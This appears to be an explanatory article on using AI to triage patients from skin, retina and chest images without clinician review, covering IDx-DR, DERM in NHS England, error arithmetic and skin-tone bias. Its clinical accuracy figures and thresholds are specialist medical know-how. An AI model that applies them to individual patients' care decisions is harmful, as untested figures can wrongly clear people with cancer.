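# Safety of AI medical triage from photographs when no human reviews the result

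## What is photo triage without a human reviewer, and where is it used?

Medical triage sorts people by whether, and how soon, they need further care, without making a final diagnosis. Software can now do part of this sorting from a photograph of the skin, the cervix or the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye). In most proposals, a clinician still looks at the image before anything happens to the patient. In unreviewed (or autonomous) use, no clinician looks first, and the software's output determines whether the person is referred to a specialist or sent home.

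A hypothetical 59-year-old man with diabetes visits a primary care clinic in the United States. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It seldom causes symptoms early on, so he needs an eye check even though he sees well. The clinic has no eye specialist, but it has a retinal camera and IDx-DR, the first system that the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised to give a result without a clinician reading the images. The steps up to his result follow those tested in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which studied 900 people at ten US primary care practices with funding from the developer.

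A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The trial's operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. A first algorithm checks only whether the images show the right part of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If the images fail, the operator tries again, up to three times in all, then puts in drops that widen the pupils and makes up to three more attempts. About 65% of participants passed this check on the first set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

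Once the images pass, separate detectors search them for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another model combines their findings into one score for the patient. The system refers the patient for further care if the score reaches the referral threshold, which the developer had fixed before the trial began. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the clinic then receives a message either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months. If the system cannot produce a result, the clinic should retest the patient immediately or refer him, according to the FDA's instructions, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces.

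If the message is negative, the man goes home, and no one who can read a retina has looked at his. Anything the software missed may go unfound until his next examination, which is a year away, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than half of people with diabetes in his country keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. A false alarm sends him to an eye specialist, who examines him and corrects the error. Most of the danger in leaving out the reviewer therefore falls on the people whom the system clears.

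### Who looks at the image

Software and clinicians can divide the work in three ways, and an accuracy figure from one of them does not automatically hold for another.

The software may only advise a clinician, who reads the image, sees the output either alongside it or after forming a first opinion, and makes the decision. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that this arrangement improves overall performance, and some evidence that it can anchor a clinician to a wrong diagnosis.

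In a second read, a clinician checks the image after the software gives its result, and can overturn that result. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that a hospital new to such a system should consider starting with second reads, and move to unreviewed use once it is confident in its own practice.

Using photo triage without human review removes the clinician's check on the model's output. It also removes the corrections that could be used to improve the model, as Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

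One service can mix these arrangements. Jia and colleagues propose sending each case down one of three paths (software alone, clinician alone, or both together) according to the stakes, the patient's history and the known weaknesses of each. Under their scheme, a "normal" result could go out unreviewed if the software was confident, but every abnormal result would go to a clinician. Services that call themselves autonomous often work in much the same way, because a clinician sees the people they flag.

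### Where it exists

Eye screening has gone furthest in adopting automated triage. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, three retinal systems have FDA clearance and Scotland has used automated triage since 2011, but most national programmes have not adopted it.

In England the National Health Service (NHS) may use DERM, which assesses close-up photographs of suspicious skin lesions, to take people off the urgent cancer pathway without review, under a three-year conditional recommendation in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that requires a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin. (NICE is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on what to adopt.)

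The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts computer-aided detection (CAD) in place of human readers of chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. CAD software scores an X-ray for signs of the disease. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO (2025) has maintained it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software in place of a human reader for chest X-rays, partly because many places have no radiologist. The software's score determines who goes on to further tests for tuberculosis, according to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, but it does not diagnose the disease. Unlike photographs, chest X-rays are made by passing radiation through the body, so skin tone, room light and phone cameras do not affect them.

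### Why clinics with few specialists want it

Roughly 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, while most ophthalmologists practise in rich ones, Retinal Physician reports. Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with a global average of 31.7 (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*). Tanzanian screening programmes can take the photographs, but the images must wait for a qualified grader. Patients get their results a few weeks later, and only about 40% of those who may have sight-threatening disease attend the eye clinic.

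In 2023 Cleland's team added a system called SELENA+ to the programme around Kilimanjaro as part of a randomised trial. The programme's medical photographer learned to use it in under an hour. The photographer drags the image files into a window on a laptop, which needs no internet connection, and a few seconds later the screen shows "Referable" or "Non-referable". The photographer then explains the result to the patient on the spot, which this photographer had never had to do before.

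There is some evidence that patients are more likely to attend a referral appointment if they get their screening result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises the RAIDERS trial in Rwanda, in which 51.5% of patients who got an immediate software result went to their appointment, against 39.6% of those who waited for human grading. These figures don't show how many diseased eyes the software passed as healthy, and a specialist on site might have done as well, if there had been one.

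Dermatologists are also in short supply, but the best-known pilot in Africa still had humans review the images. In 2024, WHO tested a phone app in five Kenyan counties, where 40 health workers collected 605 patient images and dermatologists reviewed them. du Crest (2026), in *AI and Digital Tools in Dermatology*, reports preliminary agreement of more than 80% and describes the app as useful for triage, not as a replacement for diagnosis.

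*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, 2026) reviews 20 studies, from 15 countries, of software that interprets images where patients receive care. The images include ultrasound and X-rays as well as photographs. Non-specialists needed a median of one hour of training in the studies that reported it, which makes these systems attractive to clinics without specialists. But 14 of the 20 studies had a high or very high risk of bias, and none measured whether patients' health improved.

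### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Researchers can calculate both only when they already know who is ill. A patient with a negative result, however, wants to know how likely they are to be free of the disease. The negative predictive value measures this as the share of cleared people who do not have the disease. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have it.

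Both predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. Writing *p* for prevalence:

Negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

The table shows this for 10,000 people, assuming a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 73%, which are close to figures for DERM that NICE considered. The 6% column uses the share of urgent skin cancer referrals in the UK that turn out to be cancer. The 0.5% column uses an illustrative figure for a place where no family doctor has selected the suspicious cases first.

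| Per 10,000 people tested | Prevalence 6% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 600 | 50 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 570 | 47 or 48 |
| Missed | 30 | 2 or 3 |
| Flagged, without the disease | about 2,540 | about 2,690 |
| Cleared, without the disease | about 6,860 | about 7,260 |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 1.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.6% | 99.97% |
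| Negative predictive value if everybody is cleared | 94% | 99.5% |

The same software has a higher negative predictive value in the right column because there is less disease to miss. As the last row shows, a clinic that sent everybody home without using photographs would be right about 99.5% of them at the lower prevalence. A coin toss would be right about the same share of the people it cleared. A developer who advertises a "rule-out" figure of over 99% may therefore have shown very little.

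Comparing a person's risk before and after the test is more informative than the negative predictive value alone. At 6% prevalence, a cleared person's risk falls from about 1 in 17 to about 1 in 230. At 0.5% prevalence, it falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,900. In both cases, the risk falls roughly fourteenfold.

At 6% prevalence, the system refers between four and five healthy people for each person with the disease; at 0.5%, it refers about 57. In a district with one specialist, that could use up the capacity the software was supposed to save. These numbers depend heavily on specificity, estimates of which vary even for DERM. It was 45% in one study that NICE reviewed, and the company assumed 42% in its own economic model. With 42% in the table, healthy referrals at 6% prevalence more than double, to about 5,450, while the negative predictive value falls only slightly, from 99.6% to 99.2%.

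The figures in the right-hand column are probably too favourable as well, because they assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. WHO warns against assuming this for tuberculosis. Prevalence is typically under 5% when a programme screens a whole population and 10–20% among people who come to a clinic with symptoms. The screened population is also more likely to have early disease, so the same threshold may not give the same accuracy.

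### Accuracy against what, and on whom

Every sensitivity figure depends on a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that researchers treat as the truth. For chest X-rays, WHO used laboratory detection of the tuberculosis bacterium. For skin, the natural choice is a biopsy, but doctors do not cut out every harmless-looking mole. One DERM study used a single dermatologist's opinion when there was no biopsy, and NICE's committee was concerned that this could cause bias. The problem is worst for patients the AI clears, who matter most when no human reviews the result. If they get no further test, missed cancers are never counted and the measured sensitivity is too high. Wadie found this kind of flaw, called verification bias, in 14 of the 20 studies.

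The other condition is that the patients and images in the study resemble those in the clinic. Distribution shift is a difference between the images or patients a model was trained on and those it is used on. A new camera, a dim room or a different mix of diseases can cause it. The software may give no warning, since neural networks tend to be overconfident in their predictions, according to Jia and colleagues.

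An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, but in the trial, which took place in primary care practices, sensitivity was 87%. Misses therefore rose from 3 to about 13 in every 100 people with the disease. Only part of this drop is distribution shift. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute some of it to a stricter reference standard. Expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images covering more than twice the area of retina that the software received, and these showed disease that the software's images could not. They attribute the rest to photographs by newly trained staff and to a less selected group of patients.

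All of this happened in one rich country, with one approved camera model. It is unknown how well the 87% would hold in a rural clinic in Tanzania. Cleland and colleagues found no licensed retinal system trained on African data, and chose SELENA+ partly because it had performed well in a published study from neighbouring Zambia. As of December 2024, they had not yet reported sensitivity or specificity for the Tanzanian patients in their trial.

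## What does a human reviewer catch that the software misses?

At least seven things can go wrong between the photograph and the decision. Staff can photograph the wrong spot or take an unreadable image. The patient can have a condition for which the software has no category. The score can be wrong, or the referral threshold can be too high or too low. The patient can misunderstand the message, and further care may not be available. Sensitivity and specificity reflect wrong scores and badly set thresholds, but little else on this list. A clinician has some chance of noticing most of these problems.

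### From the photograph to the decision

Suppose a GP (family doctor) in England refers a woman with a changing mole on her back. A healthcare assistant photographs the mole with a phone and a dermoscope, a lit magnifying lens for examining skin, and uploads the image to DERM.

The woman has a dozen moles, and the assistant may photograph the wrong one. DERM can then correctly score a harmless mole while a melanoma goes unexamined, and an accuracy study would count the result as a success. A dermatologist in the room would ask which mole had changed, and might find other suspicious ones by examining her whole body. The clinical experts who advised NICE valued this examination but acknowledged that services don't currently have the capacity for it. A remote dermatologist sees only what the assistant photographed, and would probably spot the mistake only if the referral letter described something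 different.

Unreadable images are easier to catch. Any clinician can see that a photograph is out of focus or that hair covers the lesion, and can ask for another. Software needs a separate quality check, like the one in IDx-DR, or it will usually return a score for any image it receives.

Conditions outside DERM's list are harder for it to catch. The list covers three cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), two pre-cancerous conditions, atypical moles and a few harmless growths. It doesn't include Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer, so DERM can only label it as something else. The patient still reaches a dermatologist if that label is another cancer, but goes home if it is a harmless growth.

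There is some evidence of this failure in other products. Clinical Services Journal's *Consumer apps failing to correctly detect skin cancers* describes a test of a research model and an app sold directly to the public. The research model did not list Merkel cell carcinoma among its top five diagnoses for any of 28 images of the disease. The app rated as low-risk 17.9% of Merkel cell carcinomas and 22.9% of amelanotic melanomas, which lack the usual dark pigment. A dermatologist who cannot name a lesion can still see that it looks odd and arrange a biopsy.

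Software can also give a wrong score to a disease included in its training. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, showed a close-up and a dermoscope image of an early melanoma to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the strongest general-purpose models. Both misidentified it as a harmless warty growth and cleared the patient for discharge. A 2015 image classifier that Lynch had retrained on public skin images identified the melanoma. Across 200 biopsied lesions, the classifier gave the right diagnosis for 62% and each general-purpose model for 42%. These were difficult lesions, since each had worried someone enough to remove it. A clinic that cannot obtain a certified device might well use a general-purpose model instead.

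Whether a human reviewer would correct a wrong score depends on the reviewer's experience. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study in which a modern AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. A second read by a nurse or a junior doctor could therefore overturn correct results as well as wrong ones.

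A badly placed threshold is almost impossible to notice in a single case, because a cancer that scores just below it gets the same "benign" result as an ordinary freckle. A clinician who looks at the picture judges it independently and may refer the patient anyway. Without a clinician, the developer's threshold alone determines whether the patient is referred. In one DERM trial, reported in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Marsden, Kemos and colleagues set the software to a sensitivity of 91% to 92.5%, to match a published estimate of 91.46% for clinicians. They accepted that the software might miss about one cancer in 12 because clinicians miss about as many.

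A clinician who explains the result in person can notice when a patient has misunderstood it. When DERM classifies a lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway, and NHS England says she should get advice to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it changes. She may take the letter to mean that the mole can never be a problem, although some lesions need treatment even when they are not cancer. Lay members of NICE's committee had the opposite worry, that patients would distrust a decision made by software alone and go back to their GP.

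A correct referral is useful only if somebody can see the patient. According to NHS England, GPs in England urgently referred more than 650,000 people for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. When a clinic is full, a clinician who knows the local services can chase an appointment or find another route, while an automated referral only adds the patient to the queue.

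### What the DERM studies measured

DERM is the most useful case for judging what a reviewer adds, because English hospitals have used it both with and without a human checking its results. Its maker, Skin Analytics, gave NICE data from NHS services covering 85,955 lesions in 72,390 people between April 2020 and November 2023. DERM's sensitivity was 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma, so it missed about one melanoma in 20.

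Only 27,747 of those lesions, about a third, could be used to calculate sensitivity. These were the lesions that hospital services had assessed with a recent version of DERM and that had a final outcome. The calculation therefore leaves out any cancers missed among the other two-thirds. If outcomes were more often missing for people whom the service had cleared, the true sensitivity could be lower than 97%.

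The table gives the other main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals show roughly how far the true value could be from the estimate because of chance alone.

| Evidence | DERM's sensitivity for cancer | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 (2023), against face-to-face review | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) |
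| DERM-005 (2024), against remote review of photographs | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |
| Thomas and colleagues (2023), two NHS trusts | 96–100% | not compared | 70.1–73.4% | not compared |

DERM-005 is the trial by Marsden and colleagues, several of whom worked for Skin Analytics. It included 67 malignant lesions, 8 of them melanomas. DERM missed four of the cancers (94.0% sensitivity) and the dermatologists missed two (97.0%). With so few cases, the results are consistent with DERM being as good as the dermatologists or considerably worse.

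Neither DERM-003 nor DERM-005 tested for equivalence, which requires deciding in advance how large a difference would matter and then checking whether the data rule it out. NICE's committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. This is a weaker claim than that DERM is equally sensitive.

DERM-003 relied on a single dermatologist's opinion when a lesion had no biopsy. If that dermatologist mistook a cancer for a harmless lesion and DERM did the same, the study would have counted DERM's answer as correct. Using a dermatologist's opinion as the reference standard may also have inflated the dermatologists' specificity, since their answers counted as correct when they agreed with it.

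Still, DERM was much less specific than the face-to-face dermatologists in DERM-003. Of every 100 people without cancer, it would have flagged 55 and they would have flagged about 23. In DERM-005, the software and the remote dermatologists would each have flagged 27 or 28. A dermatologist who can touch a lesion and ask about its history seems able to reassure many people whom a reader of photographs cannot, although differences in patients or in the software's settings could explain some of the DERM-003 gap.

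Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence independently for NICE in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*. Their pooled analysis of data supplied by the company found a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%. They estimated that using the software without human review would discharge about half of patients and send around 1% of people home with a malignant lesion. Most of these lesions would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. All the studies they analysed in full had excluded a substantial share of participants, which may have biased the results.

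EADV's *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023), a press release from a European dermatology congress, reports that the latest version of DERM detected 100% of melanomas, but there were only 59. Even a system that misses one melanoma in 20 would have about a 5% chance of catching all 59.

The company's later data are much larger. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all worked for Skin Analytics, analysed 90,236 lesions with a known outcome from services that used DERM between December 2023 and November 2025. These included 1,889 melanomas. DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 96.9%, so it had labelled about 59 of them harmless.

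### What second readers change

In the study by Thomas and colleagues, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. This figure includes every patient the reader preferred to keep on the pathway, whatever the lesion turned out to be, so it is not the rate at which DERM missed cancers. Some readers may have been cautious, and others may have seen a harmless condition that needed treatment.

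The number of cancers that a second read catches is much smaller. In its advice to NICE, Walton's group used data from the consultancy Edge Health to estimate that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. The calculation below applies that estimate and the 40–50% overturn rate to the 10,000 urgently referred patients in the previous section, 600 of whom have cancer. It combines figures from different studies, so it is only a rough guide.

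| Per 10,000 urgent referrals | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30 | 12 |
| People discharged | about 6,890 | about 3,450 to 4,140 |
| Specificity | 73% | about 37% to 44% |

The second reader finds 18 more cancers but also keeps roughly 2,740 to 3,430 people without cancer on the pathway, or between 150 and 190 for each extra cancer. Skin Analytics charges £17 for its own dermatologist to review a case. At that price, reviewing all 6,890 proposed discharges would cost about £117,000, or £6,500 for each extra cancer found, excluding the cost of additional appointments.

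Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on the 98% estimate, which is uncertain. Walton and colleagues concluded in their review that they could not assess the accuracy of DERM combined with a dermatologist. The estimate also implies that the reader catches three of every five cancers the software misses. The reader could catch fewer if the missed cancers look harmless to everybody, or if readers tend to agree with the software's "benign" result when they know it.

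In McLauchlan and colleagues' study, a dermatologist reviewed every lesion, including the ones DERM cleared. About one cleared lesion in 200 was a skin cancer and about one in 1,000 was a melanoma (negative predictive values of 99.5% and 99.9%), so a second reader rarely sees a missed cancer. These misses are known partly because of the second reads. As in DERM-003, though, a cancer that both the software and the dermatologist cleared would count as a correct discharge.

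In the same data, DERM appears to flag many of the lesions that dermatologists also find suspicious. It cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged harmless by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy showed to be harmless. The company presents the second figure as nearly one in four unnecessary biopsies avoided. It also means that DERM is much better at clearing easy cases than doubtful ones.

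The case for dropping the second read is mainly that it would save dermatologists' time. NHS England argued in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* that only automated use could really reduce the workload of first assessments, because remote review draws on the same clinicians as face-to-face clinics. Skin Analytics added that a specialist takes at least seven years to train. Both pointed out that many cancers are found among patients on routine waiting lists, where delays are long. Dermatologists have less time for those patients when they also have to confirm that harmless moles are harmless.

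Skin Analytics reports that in a pilot with about 4,000 patients at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, 21% went home after DERM and one of the company's dermatologists had both judged their lesions harmless. The company expected this to rise to as much as 38% without the second read. The hospital's own dermatologists also discharge patients later in the pathway. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* includes those discharges in its modelled totals, which are 54% without a second read and 49% with one. Most of the patients whom a second reader keeps on the pathway are therefore discharged later anyway, so removing the second read mainly saves clinicians' time.

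### The 2026 rollout

In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region would start using DERM that autumn, in a rollout lasting three years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that the rollout will cover another 9 million people and that 25 trusts in England already use the software. NICE's conditions still require a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin.

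Skin Analytics says that DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients, found more than 25,000 cancers, and detects about 98% of skin cancers. Its press release gives two figures for the share of urgent referrals the company expects the region to discharge early: up to a third and up to 40%. The company estimates that these early discharges will free 13,500 consultant hours a year.

Independent evidence on waiting times is less encouraging. *Real-world effectiveness of artificial-intelligence-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used public data from 24 NHS trusts to compare waits before and after each trust introduced AI triage. It found no consistent improvement in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis or the all-clear. The share fell at some trusts and rose at others. Trusts that still used second reads would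 have saved less time, so the study does not show how much fully unreviewed use could shorten waits. But it does suggest that faster triage often fails to shorten the wait when the delay is elsewhere, such as in biopsies or laboratory work.

### What a village clinic would lack

All these results come from a service with a lot of support around the software, and a village clinic with no dermatologist would have only some of that support.

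Photography is the easiest part to supply. In England, healthcare assistants, nurses or medical photographers take the pictures after training, and a village health worker could probably learn to do the same. The dermoscope is a lens that attaches to a phone, so a clinic could buy one. Skin Analytics (2026) has announced a certified version for a standard smartphone, but the accuracy figures above come from dermoscope images and may not hold for ordinary photographs.

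A GP's referral is harder to replace. According to NICE's committee papers, many GPs have no dermoscope and little in-depth training in dermatology, so they refer readily. Even so, they keep most rashes and infections from reaching DERM. In a village clinic, the person taking the photographs would see patients with all of these conditions. DERM has no label for a fungal infection or for leprosy, which can cause permanent nerve damage if untreated. A patient could therefore get a "benign" result that is correct about cancer and go home with a disease that needs treatment.

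The English service also sends patients with difficult lesions to dermatologists instead of using the software. About 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM, for example because hair covers them or because they are on the palms, the soles, the nails or the moist lining of the mouth. A village clinic could also refer everyone with an ineligible lesion, but it would then refer many more people. If a quarter of 10,000 people were ineligible and DERM assessed the rest with the accuracy assumed earlier, the clinic would refer about 4,800 people at a prevalence of 6%, and about 4,550 at 0.5%. Without the exclusions, it would refer about 3,100 and 2,700 respectively, but DERM would then be assessing lesions that its makers did not intend it to assess.

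People whom DERM clears by mistake depend on the advice to come back. NICE says that in England they receive their results with written advice from a healthcare professional, and they have a GP who can refer them again. The advice works less well for someone who cannot read the letter or who would lose a day's wages by returning to the clinic. It also relies on the patient being able to see the cancer change before it spreads.

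Patients DERM flags need a dermatologist, a biopsy, a laboratory to examine the tissue and a surgeon. Some will not go if this care is several hours away. Many patients in the Tanzanian eye programme never reached the eye clinic, and a skin service could lose patients the same way even if every score were correct.

Dermatologists reviewed health workers' images in the Kenyan skin pilot, so a clinic with a phone connection could begin with a second read by a remote dermatologist. NHS England advises hospitals to begin with a second read too. Knowing when to stop the second reads would be much harder for the clinic. English hospitals can compare DERM's results with biopsies, but a clinic without access to a pathology laboratory could only measure how often the dermatologist disagreed with the software, and would seldom learn which of them was right.

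## Is it less accurate on darker skin, and is skin tone the reason?

Skin software usually does worse on the patients a village clinic in Africa would see, most of whom have brown or black skin. Those patients also have more infections and much less cancer than the people in most training images, so a low accuracy figure from such a clinic doesn't show whether skin tone or disease caused the errors. Developers need to know which it is, because errors caused by tone call for more images of the same diseases on dark skin, while errors caused by disease call for images of scabies and ringworm on skin of any tone. Most researchers have blamed tone. Newer evidence suggests that disease matters at least as much for software trained only on cancer, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable effect of tone.

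### Why skin tone could matter

Researchers usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps from type I (very light) to type VI (very dark). Redness is one of the main signs of inflammation, infection and burns, but on types V and VI it often looks purple, brown or grey, according to Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*. Because redness is harder to see on dark skin, clinicians tend to miss atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema, or rate it as milder than it is. Software that has learned to look for red patches could make the same mistakes.

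Skin tone also affects contrast, so a brown mole stands out much less on dark skin than on pale skin. The dark marks that acne leaves behind appear almost only on darker skin. Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues (2024), in *PASSION for Dermatology*, warn that these differences make it risky to fill gaps in the training data with computer-generated images. A generated melanoma on dark skin might have obvious redness and a pale border, which real ones do not have.

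Software can learn to recognise disease on dark skin only from images of it, and these are scarce. Up to 80% of the images in Fitzpatrick17k and SkinCAP, two widely used research collections, show white skin (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology*). Some products have also reached the market without tests on dark skin. The FDA approved DermaSensor, an AI device for detecting melanoma, on data from white patients only, Healio (2025) reports. Dermatologists are also worse at recognising melanoma on darker skin, so lower software accuracy there does not by itself mean that a human reviewer would have done better.

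### How large are the gaps?

Reviews of the field mostly agree that AI is less accurate on dark skin. Dowie (2025), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology for Darker Skin*, reached this conclusion about skin types IV to VI from eight papers. Innocent, Anyakorah and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI for neglected tropical diseases that affect the skin and found reported drops in accuracy of up to 20% on darker skin. The typical drop may be much smaller.

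A fair comparison needs patients with similar diseases and different skin tones. In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues published a US collection that comes close, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). It has 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, in comparable numbers for skin types I–II, III–IV and V–VI, with broadly the same mix of diagnoses in each group. Models of that period did worse on the darker skin. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, say that pooled analyses found a gap of a few points of AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

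*Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger gap. It tested Skin Image Search, a free online app, on 123 photographs of type VI skin that people had sent to a telehealth company in Kampala in early 2018. Three general practitioners had agreed on a diagnosis for each photograph. The app lists the five conditions it rates most likely, and the right one was on the list for 21 photographs (17%). The app's developer, First Derm, reports 69.9%.

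Kamulegeya and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training images, of which an estimated 5–10% showed black skin. But they had no photographs of light skin from the same service for comparison. The app's accuracy also varied greatly by disease. It reportedly ranked the right condition first for 80% of dermatitis images but got none of the 33 fungal infections right. All of these patients had type VI skin, so skin tone alone cannot explain the difference between diseases. The team suggests that the app had trained on many images of dermatitis, which is common in Europe, and too few of fungal infections.

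The 80% figure presumably covers only part of the study's dermatitis group. That group had 20 images, so 80% would be 16, but the app ranked the right condition first for only about 11 images in total. Fungal infections account for only some of the failures. Even with those infections excluded, the app had the right condition on its list for only 21 of 90 images (23%).

Gottfrois's team trained a model on African patients from the start. Between 2020 and 2023, dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania used mobile phones to photograph 1,653 patients and diagnosed them by examination and follow-up. The resulting PASSION dataset has 4,901 images. The team trained a standard image classifier on about 80% of the patients to distinguish eczema, fungal infections, scabies and other conditions, then tested it on the rest.

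The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each category, so a common disease does not dominate the result.

| Fitzpatrick type | Test images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| III | 303 | 0.72 |
| IV | 254 | 0.66 |
| V | 341 | 0.70 |
| VI | 88 | 0.73 |

Accuracy did not fall as skin got darker, so a model trained on dark skin can evidently be about as accurate on it as on medium skin. The test included no results for the lightest skin (types I and II), where accuracy might have been higher. Skin tone and disease are also partly linked in these data, because most patients in Guinea had type VI skin and 60% of the Guinean cases were fungal infections.

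Age made a bigger difference than skin tone. A classifier trained only on patients over 16 scored 0.43, against 0.68 for one trained on the same number of images from all ages. The clinic also mattered. Classifiers trained on two of the three collection centres averaged 0.61 on a test set that included the third, while those trained on all three averaged 0.68.

Even the best of these scores is too low to send people home without review. When the team combined all of each patient's images, balanced accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.64. The classifier also missed 21% of the images showing impetigo, a contagious bacterial infection. A patient with eczema and undetected impetigo might receive a steroid, which can help the bacteria grow.

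### Could different diseases explain the gap?

*Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* (Han, Cho and colleagues) gives a rough picture of how skin problems differ between continents, based on 1.69 million requests to a free online skin app. Infections made up 17.1% of the app's predictions in Africa and 11.5% in Europe, while cancers made up 0.9% in Africa and 2.6% in North America. These are the app's guesses about photographs that people chose to upload, not confirmed diagnoses, and only 2.9% of requests came from Africa.

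The same model's accuracy on Korean hospital photographs varied widely by disease. Its first answer was correct for 90% of images of haemangiomas (growths of blood vessels, here mostly in small children) and 8% of images of tinea versicolor, a common fungal infection. Skin tone is unlikely to explain this difference, because it varies much less among Korean patients than between continents.

According to Kunwor and colleagues, Rikhye and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial teledermatology system's errors were more closely associated with the type of skin condition than with patients' demographics. Other researchers cannot check this because the data are not public. The change in patient population was also fairly mild.

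Kunwor's team tested the idea on public images with a much bigger change of disease. They compared four models:

- a cancer model, trained on close-up dermoscope images of skin growths
- DermLIP and MONET, each trained on a broad range of skin images and text
- DINOv3, a general-purpose model trained on everyday pictures

The team kept each model fixed, using it only to convert images into lists of numbers, and trained a simple classifier to diagnose from those numbers. They did this with three sets of images. The first contained the familiar kinds of growths, in eight categories. The second was SCIN, a collection of photographs contributed by members of the US public, mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions that are not growths. The team used 6,517 of these images, in seven categories. The third was DDI, where the classifier only had to separate malignant from benign.

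The team measured the effect of disease as the fall in balanced accuracy from the familiar growths to SCIN, and the effect of skin tone as the difference between the best and worst of the three tone groups in DDI.

| Model | Familiar growths | SCIN | Fall | Tone gap on DDI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 (0.03–0.28) |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 (0.03–0.26) |
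| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 (0.02–0.20) |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 (0.05–0.31) |

On SCIN, the cancer model scored 0.21, where guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14. Its performance varied much less with skin tone, and it did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the disease affects performance more than skin tone does.

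The team tested whether the cancer model did badly only because it had never been taught the names of these conditions. They used a test that doesn't require a model to name a condition. For each image, they found the ten others with the most similar lists of numbers and calculated the share that showed the same kind of condition. They then subtracted the share expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of each category's share. On growths, the cancer model's neighbours matched 42 percentage points more often than chance. On SCIN, the advantage was only 6 points, compared with 23 for DermLIP, 16 for DINOv3 and 14 for MONET.

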